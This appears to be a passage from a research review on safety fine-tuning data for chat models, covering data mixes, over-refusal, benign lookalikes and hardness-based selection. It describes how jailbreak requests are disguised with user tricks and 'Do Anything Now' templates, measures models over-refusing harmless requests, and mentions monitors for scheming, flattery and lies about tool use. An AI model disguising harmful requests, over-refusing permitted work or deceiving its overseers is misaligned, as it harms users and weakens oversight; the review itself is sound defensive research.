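The least encouraging result in the table is for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics. Safety-only training lowered its MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 60.4%, and adding the 12,000 general examples raised it only to 61.4%. That is five more correct answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. Adding the examples also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 0.05% to 16.25%, so a developer who used them to protect the model's mathematics would have made it much less safe on this benchmark, with almost no improvement in mathematics.

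General data may restore only the skills it trains. OpenOrca takes its prompts from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, many of them multiple-choice, and probably contains little competition mathematics. This would explain why Qwen2.5 7B recovered half of its small loss on MMLU but less than a tenth of its loss on MATH-500. It would also explain why the Llama model trained on mixed data scored higher on MMLU than the original model, since its training data included questions in that form.

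In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, fine-tuning similarly improved the model's open-ended answers but made its translation worse. The score for translation into English fell from 37.8 to 32.5 on a standard scale from 0 to 100. After a further round of training on pairs of better and worse responses, it fell to 29.5, even though GPT-4 preferred the model's open-ended answers even more often. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of translation examples in the training data. That seems plausible, but they did not test it by adding some.

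This explanation fits the other models' results less well. With the same OpenOrca data, Llama recovered 9.4 of the 13.2 points it had lost on MATH-500, and Mistral rose from 0.4% to 14.4%, above its score before any safety training. OpenOrca should not have helped these models so much if it contains too little mathematics to help Qwen. They probably had not forgotten their mathematics. Safety-only training had made them refuse harmless requests, and almost any set of ordinary questions with answers would have taught them to respond again. If so, general data can restore performance on tasks it does not cover, as long as the model still has the skill.

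The general data may also have caused some of Qwen2.5 7B's loss in mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B was much better at mathematics than the other 7B model, and training on GPT-4's answers to simpler tasks may have trained it to write shorter or less careful solutions. Mou and colleagues found that the weights changed much more when general data was added than with safety-only training, so the general data was not keeping the model near its starting point. They did not train a model on OpenOrca alone, which would show whether the remaining ten-point loss comes from the safety examples, the general examples or both.

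Until someone runs that comparison, it is safest to assume that generic instructions can stop a model from refusing everything but may not preserve a demanding skill. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text restored GPT-3's reading scores, which suggests including some of the original training material. For mathematics, the obvious choice would be worked solutions at the level the model had already reached.

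### General data and over-refusal

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes two steps that reduced over-refusal in a Brazilian model after its developers added refusals without adding general data. They first raised the general data from 200 to 1,700 examples while keeping the same 1,539 refusals, and over-refusal fell from 50.0% to 23.5%. For the final version, they kept the proportion of general data almost unchanged but increased a separate set of helpful answers from 145 to 280, with extra weight on people in a crisis. Over-refusal fell to 11.8%. The 135 added answers, which addressed the kinds of requests the model was wrongly refusing, thus reduced over-refusal by about the same proportion as the 1,500 added general examples.

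Because several things had changed between these versions, the developers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained six models on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, with general data making up 10% to 60% of the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The models refused every harmful request in the test until general data reached 40% of the mix, after which they refused between 87.5% and 93.8%. The developers recommend 40% general data.

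The fall in over-refusal is large enough to take seriously, but the exact optimum is unreliable. The test had 34 harmless prompts and 16 harmful ones, so the rise at 60% is only two more refusals, and the lowest safety score reflects two harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. Each mix also had only one training run. The axis shows the percentage of general data, and the rest of each mix contained 280 helpful answers as well as the safety data. The safety share fell from about 76% to 34% across the scan, so even the mix with the most general data had a higher safety share than most of those that Mou and colleagues tested.

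The scan did not measure capability. The final model, whose mix was 48.3% general data, scored about the same as its predecessor on three Brazilian exams, but both models were close to chance, so their scores could not have fallen much. Its score on following strict formatting instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. These scores are consistent with a test of 36 prompts, in which case the drop is only two prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that general data reduces over-refusal in this model, but it provides almost no evidence about the alignment tax.

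### When more safety data makes a model less safe

The weighted objective assumes that the safety examples show safe behavior. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *DataRx* what can happen when they do not. They were studying how to preserve safety while tuning chat models for tasks such as mathematics, medical questions and translation. They trained three models on seven tasks using LoRA, and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. They drew the safety examples at random from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives the average attack success rates.

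| Model | Task data only | With BeaverTails | With Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 37.8 |

Mixing in BeaverTails nearly tripled the success rate of attacks on Llama, while the same proportion of the other safety dataset cut it by more than half. This is probably because BeaverTails contains unsafe or useless responses alongside good ones. For example, one prompt asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the target response tells a story about a friend who enjoys eating bugs. A model trained on enough such examples learns to go along with harmful requests. When the researchers instead selected refusals that corrected the model's own weaknesses, the same proportion of BeaverTails data lowered Llama's attack success rate to 13.7%. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points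 with any of the datasets, so the choice of examples affected safety far more than capability.

For models tuned on GSM8K, raising the proportion of random BeaverTails data made them less safe, as one would expect if each addition gives more weight to bad examples. A small amount of Aegis data brought most of the benefit, but larger amounts sometimes raised attack success again. Changes that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more harmless XSTest prompts.

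*GR-SAP* (2026) found a similar reversal with safety examples generated for the purpose. The researchers tuned Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on mathematics and other tasks, and raised the mixing ratio of safety data from 0 to 0.3. A ratio of 0.1 was enough to preserve safety on every task, but harm often increased at higher ratios. On WildJailbreak, for instance, Llama 3's harmfulness score after GSM8K training rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the ratio approached 0.3.

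The cause of these reversals is not established. *GR-SAP* suggests that the additional data adds noise that blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit to the few kinds of risk that its safety examples cover. The models in both projects had earlier safety training, so a large batch of new examples could disturb refusals that already worked. The same amount might well improve a model without such training, because it has no refusals to disturb.

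### Does a good ratio transfer?

One rule of thumb is to make refusals about 5% of the fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), for example, cites Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that this share is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The experiments by Bianchi and colleagues support a small share for plain requests, but only for the few models they trained.

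In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned five models on refusals alone. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. Mixing in helpful examples made the models selective again, but the ratio needed differed between models. With 5% refusals in the mix, the Arabic model ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful requests and 17.7% of harmless ones, while Fanar, also an Arabic model, refused 79.0% and 8.6%. If the goal is to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, 5% is enough for ALLaM but too little for Fanar. The researchers did not train every run for the same amount, and they caution that their best ratios do not transfer.

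The weighted objective suggests that the right share of safety data depends on the model's earlier training. The share sets the weights on the safety and general losses, but not the size of those losses. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, its loss on refusal examples is low, so even a large share of them will change it only slightly. The same data will have a large effect on a model that rarely refuses. The right share may also depend on model size, since Meta found that its small Llama 3 model needed a larger safety share than the big one to become equally safe.

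The proportion of safety data that has worked varies widely. About 1% Aegis data was enough to protect a Llama 3 model that could already refuse, whereas the Manacá developers recommend a mix with roughly half refusals for a small model that initially refused almost nothing. With sound safety data, a larger proportion of general data usually preserves more capability and reduces over-refusal, but leaves the model easier to attack. Developers can expect the same pattern in a new model, but have to find the right ratio by experiment.

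## Which kinds of requests the safety data should cover

Two safety datasets of the same size, mixed with the same general data, can produce very different models if they cover different requests. Researchers often recommend "diverse" safety data, but a dataset can be diverse in several ways. It can cover many categories of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons, or several languages. It can also include disguised requests as well as plain ones, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Diversity of one kind does not guarantee the others. For example, ten thousand requests could cover every known category of harm and still all be harmful, plainly worded and in English.

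Four studies from 2024 to 2026 compared safety data for chat models by category, disguise or the presence of lookalikes, but none varied the language of the data. Aakanksha and colleagues trained on six languages but compared different shares of safety data rather than different languages.

### Plain and disguised, harmful and harmless

*WildTeaming at Scale* has the clearest comparison. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 50,000 plain harmful requests, 50,000 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 83,000 disguised harmful requests and 79,000 disguised harmless ones. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests. The harmful ones span 13 categories of risk, and the harmless ones include double meanings ("How can I hack my way through a jungle?"), definitions, historical questions and sensitive topics.

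To make the disguises, the researchers first collected tricks that real users had tried on chatbots, such as adding a disclaimer or inventing a fictional world. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then rewrote each plain request using two to seven of the most common tricks. They did this for both harmful and harmless requests, so a disguise did not reveal which kind a request was.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. They then trained other models with some types left out. In the table, the first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the next two show the share of harmless requests that the model refused. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

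| Types of safety data | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | "Do Anything Now" attacks | Plain harmless, refused | Disguised harmless, refused | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 5.84 | 75.9 |
| All four | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 6.29 | 74.6 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 6.06 | 73.9 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 6.21 | 72.4 |
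| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 6.08 | 74.5 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 6.16 | 72.6 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 | 6.15 | 73.5 |

Training on plain requests again gave little protection against disguised attacks. Training on disguised requests protected somewhat better against plain ones, but the model still answered about a fifth of the plain harmful requests. A developer who wants protection against both kinds therefore needs to include both in the safety data.

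Benign lookalikes mattered most when the training data included disguised requests. The model trained only on harmful requests, both plain and disguised, refused 136 of 250 disguised harmless requests. The model trained only on plain harmful requests refused five, and the model trained on all four types refused four. The disguised harmful examples evidently taught the model to treat a disguise as a sign of harm, and the disguised lookalikes corrected this. Adding plain lookalikes to the plain harmful requests had a much smaller effect, reducing refusals of plain harmless prompts from 10.4% to 6.4%, or by ten prompts.

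Adding disguised harmless requests to the disguised harmful ones also made the models harder to attack, cutting the success rate of "Do Anything Now" attacks from 44.3% to 16.0%. A likely reason is that a model trained only on disguised harmful requests can refuse them by recognizing their style, and people wrote the "Do Anything Now" templates in a different style. When harmless requests share the style of the harmful ones, the model has to rely on what the user is asking for. The researchers did not test this explanation.

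If the researchers made the partial mixes by dropping types from the full mix, those mixes were also smaller, and their size could explain some of the differences in results. A second series of runs largely rules this out for disguised requests. Every mix in that series had 60,000 safety examples, yet the model trained only on disguised requests still answered 15.7% of plain harmful ones, compared with 2.5% for the model trained on all four types. There were no equal-size runs for the lookalikes, but a smaller dataset could hardly explain a rise in over-refusal from 1.6% to 54.4%.

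### How many benign lookalikes

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models over-refused because the training data had too few lookalikes. Li and colleagues measured how many are needed. They trained models on 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 harmful requests combined with 600 to 1,400 lookalikes, then tested them on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

With 1,200 harmful requests and no lookalikes, the model refused 12.0% of the harmless prompts. Adding 600 lookalikes lowered this to 4.0%, and adding 1,200 lowered it to 1.4%. Unsafe responses rose only slightly, from 17 to 22 out of 2,000. The researchers settled on 1,200 of each, but neighboring combinations did about as well. With 1,000 harmful requests and 1,400 lookalikes, for example, the model refused two fewer harmless prompts and gave eight more unsafe responses. These results support using roughly equal numbers of each, but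 they don't establish an exact ratio.

These low refusal rates did not carry over to other tests. In the main experiment, a Llama model trained on the final dataset of 2,400 examples refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts across five public benchmarks, partly because the researchers used a higher learning rate for that run. The grid's harmless prompts were also easier for the model because they came from the same process that generated the training lookalikes.

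Even so, the lookalikes were worth including. A model trained only on 2,400 harmful requests refused 56.5% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 2.1% of harmful ones. A model trained only on 2,400 lookalikes refused 18.1% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe responses to 27.4% of the harmful ones. The model trained on the mixed dataset gave unsafe responses to 4.4% of harmful prompts.

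The kind of lookalike seems to matter as much as the number of lookalikes. Li and colleagues based their method for writing lookalikes on FalseReject, an earlier over-refusal dataset, whereas WildJailbreak's plain lookalikes follow the categories of XSTest. The table compares the refusal rates of models trained on each dataset without general data.

| Model | Safety data | XSTest, refused (%) | FalseReject, refused (%) |
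|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Li and colleagues (2,400) | 34.8 | 10.5 |
| | WildJailbreak (262,000) | 6.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Li and colleagues (2,400) | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| | WildJailbreak (262,000) | 6.0 | 56.3 |

Both models did far better on the test that resembled the lookalikes in their training data. After training on WildJailbreak, which has more than 100,000 lookalikes, the models still refused about half of FalseReject's prompts. A developer who writes lookalikes to match one benchmark is therefore likely to overestimate how well the model will respond to ordinary users.

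### Categories of harm

Safety data can protect a model better in some categories than in others, even when it covers them all. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on the full mix lowered the attack success rate from 54.8% to zero for requests about drugs and chemical or biological weapons, from 76.9% to 17.3% for cybercrime, and only from 33.8% to 20.0% for copyright violations.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a better balance of harm categories makes a small safety dataset more effective. They had a language model label each safety example published by Bianchi and colleagues with its categories of harm. They then drew samples either at random or equally from each category, added them to 20,000 Alpaca examples, and trained Llama 2 7B on the combined data with LoRA.

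They also tried a stricter selection, which they call behavior-aware. It draws equally from each category but keeps only harmful requests whose target response is a refusal, excluding those with a safe response that isn't a refusal. The table shows attack success rates on disguised prompts from SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark.

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced categories | Balanced, refusals only |
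|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

At 150 examples, balancing the categories lowered attack success by four points, and keeping only refusals lowered it by another three. Adding 50 more random examples would have had about the same effect as both changes together. At 1,000 examples, the combined gain was less than a point, probably because a large random sample already covers most categories. The effect of balance alone is uncertain even at small sizes, since results differed by several points between random samples of 150.

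Keeping only refusals conflicts with the argument for including harmless requests that look harmful. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal on XSTest rose as they added more refusals, even though the mix included 20,000 everyday instructions. Their method suits a developer with only a hundred or so safety examples, but offers little to one with thousands.

Li and colleagues measured coverage more finely than a list of categories allows. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics such as biological weapons. They selected 1,200 harmful requests that together activated as many safety-related features as possible for their length. Averaged over six sets of harmful prompts, a model trained on this selection gave unsafe responses 8.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a model trained on a random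 selection.

They also trained a model on requests chosen to cover as few of these features as possible. Its average was 13.2%, almost the same as for the random selection. They cite this poor result as evidence that coverage matters, but if coverage were the main cause of the improvement, the narrowest selection should have done clearly worse than a random one. The requests selected for broad coverage may have been better for some other reason, such as being short and direct.

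### Explicit and implicit harm

*Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests by what makes them harmful. An explicitly harmful request mentions dangerous or forbidden content, whatever the user intends. To handle it safely, a model has to recognize that content, for instance by knowing that acetomorphine is heroin, although the name resembles acetaminophen, a common painkiller. An implicitly harmful request mentions nothing forbidden but has a malicious purpose, such as insulting or manipulating someone.

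The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than SFT. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. They started from chat models and combined the safety data with about 260,000 general examples. As they added safety data without regard to type, the model's handling of implicit harm improved quickly and then leveled off, while its handling of explicit harm kept improving. They reported that the best safety required at least 60,000 of these safety examples. They concluded that about 13,000 could do nearly as well if 10,000 covered explicit harm and 3,000 covered implicit harm, and their final dataset added 1,000 that covered both.

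The table shows results for Qwen2 7B. The safety column gives the percentage of safe responses to difficult prompts from a search app.

| Training | Safety examples | Safe responses | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.5 | 66.3 | 88.4 |
| DPO, unsorted | 20,000 | 69.9 | 66.2 | 88.4 |
| DPO, unsorted | 60,000 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 78.7 |
| DPO, chosen by type | 14,000 | 75.3 | 66.2 | 87.6 |
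| Modified DPO, chosen by type | 14,000 | 90.2 | 68.9 | 88.3 |

The paper's main comparison, between the last row and the unsorted data, overstates the benefit of selecting examples, because most of the rise to 90.2% came from the modified training method, which ignores the less informative parts of each response. Selection still considerably reduced the amount of data needed. With ordinary DPO, the 14,000 chosen examples made the model about as safe as 60,000 unsorted ones did, and five points safer than 20,000 did.

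The loss of capability seems to have depended more on the number of examples than on their type. Training on 60,000 examples lowered Qwen's scores by eight points on MMLU and ten on GSM8K, but training on 20,000 unsorted examples barely lowered them. With the larger set, all twelve of Qwen's benchmark scores fell by 9% to 12% of their original values. Forgetting would normally damage some skills more than others, so a drop this even may instead mean that Qwen refused about a tenth of the questions or answered them in the wrong form. Llama 3 8B's scores fell less evenly, which fits forgetting better.

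Fine-tuning alone never raised the share of safe responses to explicitly harmful requests above 90%. When Tan and colleagues let the model look up relevant text and check its own answer, the share rose from 72.9% to 90.1%, while average capability stayed about the same. This suggests a limit to the idea that safety training activates existing knowledge, since the model may never have learned about a particular drug or slur.

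The recommended proportions also depend on an unusual definition of safety. In the paper's examples, a model should refuse to discuss certain political events, and should refuse to help a frightened person stay safe if that person uses a racial slur. Many developers would count some of these refusals as over-refusal. A developer with different rules might need far fewer explicit examples, because the model would have fewer forbidden subjects to learn.

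### Mixed results for safety classifiers

Research on safety classifiers, which judge whether a conversation is safe, gives less support for diverse training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on deliberately narrow data and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including disguised attacks, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools.

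They then tested whether variety itself helps, beyond raising the chance that one of the added kinds resembles the test. For each kind of failure, they trained one classifier on the narrow data plus all six other kinds, and six classifiers on the narrow data plus one other kind each. They counted a failure as caught by the group of six if any of the six flagged it. The single classifier did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but the results were similar on most kinds. The comparison somewhat favors the group of six, because each classifier could wrongly flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. Variety may therefore help more than these results suggest.

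Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained a classifier that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. After fifty passes through a fixed set of 500 examples, its accuracy score was within 3% of the score of a classifier trained on the full dataset. They drew the 500 examples at random, so the small set probably still covered most kinds of harm. Although they present the experiment as a test of diversity, it shows only that a classifier can learn from few distinct examples, which could still span a wide range of harms.

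Neither result transfers directly to chat models. A classifier only has to produce a verdict, so its training data doesn't need to preserve a general ability to hold a conversation or write code. A chat model must also decide how to respond, and it can refuse a request because the request is disguised. The classifiers' results are most relevant to whether safety extends to unfamiliar kinds of harm. Like the results on lookalikes, they show that training helps most with cases that resemble the training data.

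Feng and colleagues also tested classifiers on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, and the main classifier flagged none of them. They did not translate any harmful conversations, so the classifier may have flagged nothing because it could not recognize harm in Swahili.

### Does broader coverage protect capability?

These studies show that broader coverage can make a model safer and, when it includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, reduce over-refusal. None of them shows that broader coverage protects a model's knowledge or reasoning.

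In *WildTeaming at Scale*, general capability barely fell with any of the six safety mixes. MMLU scores ranged from 49.3% to 49.9%, compared with 49.5% without safety data, probably because the 300,000 general examples already preserved the relevant skills. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores also differed too little to rank the mixes. The paper reports two MT-Bench scores for the model trained on plain requests, 6.21 and 5.97, which differ by as much as the highest and lowest scores among the six mixes in the main table.

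The worst over-refusal also didn't show up in general benchmark scores. The model trained only on harmful requests refused more than half of the disguised harmless ones, yet it won 73.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons, within a point of the model trained on all four types. AlpacaEval probably contains few requests that look like attacks. A novelist who asks for help with a crime scene could find the first model much less useful than the second.

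Li and colleagues provide a harder test, because they used no general data. Their chat model's MATH-500 score fell from 57.3% to 55.2% after training on their 2,400 examples, which included lookalikes, and to 54.5% after training on 19,000 examples without them. As on MMLU, the loss was slightly smaller with the 2,400 examples. The difference could come from the lookalikes or from the much smaller dataset. Separating the two would require capability scores for a model trained on 2,400 harmful requests alone. They trained such a model from a different starting point, but reported only its safety and over-refusal.

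Pham and colleagues found that helpfulness stayed stable whichever type of safety example they added. However, they measured helpfulness with a model that scores written answers, and they did not test knowledge or mathematics.

Good coverage may still protect capability indirectly, by letting a developer reach the same safety with fewer examples. Tan and colleagues' results fit this, since their 14,000 chosen examples avoided the losses that came with 60,000 unsorted ones. But using fewer examples protects capability only where the larger dataset would have harmed it, and in *WildTeaming at Scale* even 200,000 examples did little harm.

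## Whether harder safety examples help

Using fewer safety examples can protect capability, but the model must still become safe enough. One way to shrink a dataset is to leave out requests the model already refuses and keep those it still answers harmfully. Several research groups have tried this, using different methods to find the requests a particular model handles worst.

### Measuring difficulty

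Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured difficulty by letting a model answer the same request 64 times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Three safety classifiers labeled every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them agreed. The difficulty of a request p is then

h(p) = harmful answers to p / all sampled answers to p

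If 48 of the 64 answers are harmful, h(p) is 48/64, or 0.75. If only one is harmful, h(p) is about 0.016.

The SFT loss suggests why the first request should teach the model more. Suppose we ignore an answer's exact wording and consider only whether it is safe. The model gives a safe answer with probability 1 − h, so a safe target response adds −log(1 − h) to the loss. That is 1.39 for the request with 48 harmful answers and 0.016 for the request with one.

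This difficulty score depends on the model as much as on the request. Another model might refuse the same request all 64 times, giving the request a difficulty of 0, and further training changes the score for the first model too. Gupta and colleagues gave 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak to two chat models that already had safety training. Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers to 2,607 of them, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave none to 2,504. Some of these zeros are luck, since a model that answers a request harmfully 1% of the time has about an even chance of giving no harmful answer in 64 attempts.

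### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta and colleagues kept the requests that had drawn at least one harmful and at least one safe answer, 2,388 for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. For each request, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the target. They used LoRA to train one copy of each model on the hardest half of its requests and another on a random half. Both copies were trained on the same number of examples for the same number of updates, and any request that appeared in both halves had the same target.

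Two further runs alternated the harmful requests with an equal number of disguised harmless requests that resemble them. A control run used only plain harmless requests. The harmful requests and the disguised harmless ones come from WildJailbreak, and the plain ones come from another collection, WildGuardMix. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Training data | Disguised harmful, attack success | Disguised harmless, refused | Plain harmless, refused |
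|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| | Plain harmless only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| | Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| | Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| | Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| | Random half and lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| | Plain harmless only | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| | Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
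| | Random half | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| | Hardest half and lookalikes | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| | Random half and lookalikes | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Without lookalikes in the training data, the difficulty of the safety examples made little difference. Training on either the easier or the harder half of the pool was enough to stop nearly all the attacks, and it also taught the models to refuse most disguised requests, whether or not they were harmful.

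With lookalikes, training on the hardest half of the harmful requests protected the 8B model better than training on a random half, with an attack success rate of 5.1% against 7.9%. But the lookalikes reduced over-refusal less with the hard half. They cut refusals of disguised harmless requests from 83.8% to 49.0% with the hard half, and from 78.6% to 30.0% with the random half. For every hundred requests of each kind, the model trained on the hard half stopped about three more attacks but mistakenly refused 19 more harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier requests in the random half help a model learn finer distinctions, but they did not test this.

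A developer could also make a model safer, but more prone to over-refusal, by using random examples with fewer lookalikes. A straight line between the two random runs on the 8B model gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. At an attack success rate of 5.1%, a model trained on random examples would refuse about 58% of disguised harmless requests, whereas the model trained on hard examples refused 49%. On the 3B model the figures are 75% and 66%. Hard examples thus look somewhat better than leaving out lookalikes. However, the real trade-off may curve below the straight line, and checking this would require runs with intermediate numbers of lookalikes.

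The two halves also differed less than their names suggest. On the 8B model, a request needed only six harmful answers out of 64 to enter the hardest half, and a random half of the same pool shares about half its requests with the hardest half. A sharper contrast might have produced a larger effect. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the 3B control run lowered attack success by eight points without any safety examples. The three-point gap is small by comparison, although it appeared on both models and there was a similar but smaller gap on WildGuardMix's disguised requests.

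In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues sorted harmful requests from the Aegis dataset into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal and added one group or the other to task-specific fine-tuning data. Adding the requests that the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success than adding the other group on all three models tested. The quality of the responses can't explain the difference, since they were identical, but the two groups may have covered different kinds of harm.

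Neither comparison shows whether hard examples protect capability. Gupta and colleagues tested only safety and refusals, and Zhang and colleagues report only attack success rates for their two groups.

### Selecting by internal refusal signals

Counting harmful answers can miss differences between requests that a model nearly always refuses. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing 5,000 requests means generating 320,000 answers. Other methods use the model's internal state.

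The full *DataRx* method compares this state with two reference points. One is the average state for refusals of harmful requests, and the other is the average for harmful answers. For a request with a response, the refusal score R is the cosine similarity to the refusal average minus the cosine similarity to the harmful average, averaged over the model's layers. Each safety example then gets the score

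R(request with the dataset's safe response) − R(request with the model's own response)

and Zhang and colleagues train on the examples with the largest gap. A high score requires a request that the model handles badly and a target response that clearly refuses. The method therefore selects for quality as well as difficulty. This probably accounts for much of its advantage over random selection from BeaverTails, where many of the target responses are unsafe.

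In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to reasoning models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from a model's internal state. In poorly protected models, the estimate often rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The researchers ranked about 40,000 WildJailbreak examples by the size of this drop and selected the top 700 for training.

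This method finds requests whose harm the model detects but does not act on, so its score differs from difficulty measured by harmful answers. If a model never recognizes a request as harmful, the probe's estimate stays low throughout and cannot fall far, so the request can get a low score even if all 64 answers to it are harmful.

The table compares the 700 selected examples with the full set and with 5,616 examples chosen with the help of a safety classifier. The models are versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. All results are percentages.

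| Model | Safety examples | Plain requests, attack success | Disguised requests, attack success | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 32.0 | 19.0 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| | About 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| | 5,616 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| | 700 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 7B | None | 31.2 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 41.8 |
| | About 40,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
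| | 5,616 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 43.7 | 40.4 |
| | 700 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 44.7 | 41.2 |

Disguised attacks succeeded three to six times as often against the models trained on 700 examples as against those trained on the full set. Yin and colleagues call the safety of the two groups comparable, which is fair when both are compared with the untrained models.

On MMLU-Pro, the models lost 2.0 and 2.5 points after training on the full set, and 1.0 and 0.7 after training on the selected examples. On ARC-Challenge, Llama scored slightly higher after either kind of training, while Qwen lost 1.9 points with the full set and 0.6 with the selected one. ARC-Challenge has fewer than 1,200 test questions, so differences of about a point may be chance. The MMLU-Pro results are better evidence that the smaller set did less damage, but they do not show that choosing the requests by their drop was the reason, because Yin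 and colleagues did not train a model on 700 random examples. A random 700 might have done about as well, since Xie and colleagues got most of the safety gain in another reasoning model from ten examples.

### Moderate difficulty and easy-to-hard order

Two methods from other kinds of training do not simply favor the hardest examples. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected requests of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning. After short SFT on 100 examples, their model answered each candidate request several times, and a grader scored the answers for safety, consistency and usefulness. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the average reward. They discarded the easiest 10% of requests and sampled from the rest, favoring those near the average difficulty.

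This preference makes sense because of how their training algorithm works. The model writes a group of responses to a request, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage,

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four responses get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, A is +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. If all four get the same reward, A is 0 for each and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This often happens when a request is very easy or so hard that every response fails.

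With the selected data, the reward rose steadily and leveled off, whereas training on randomly sampled data did not converge. Sun and colleagues show this only with a training reward curve. Their complete method largely preserved capability, with the 7B model's average over five benchmarks falling from 65.5% to 64.8%. But the method also trained on mathematics and code and removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about how the choice of difficulty affects capability.

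Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept all the data and changed the order. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and started from three chat models with their refusals removed. To score a pair, they generated one response from the model and measured its similarity in meaning to each response in the pair:

m = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

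A pair is hard when m is low, because the model's own response resembles the unsafe one. Training went from easy to hard in three stages, and harder pairs were added gradually within each stage. On three sets of harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses fell to an average of 9.9%, compared with 23.5% after ordinary DPO. Ordering the pairs without the stages lowered the average only to about 19%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method.

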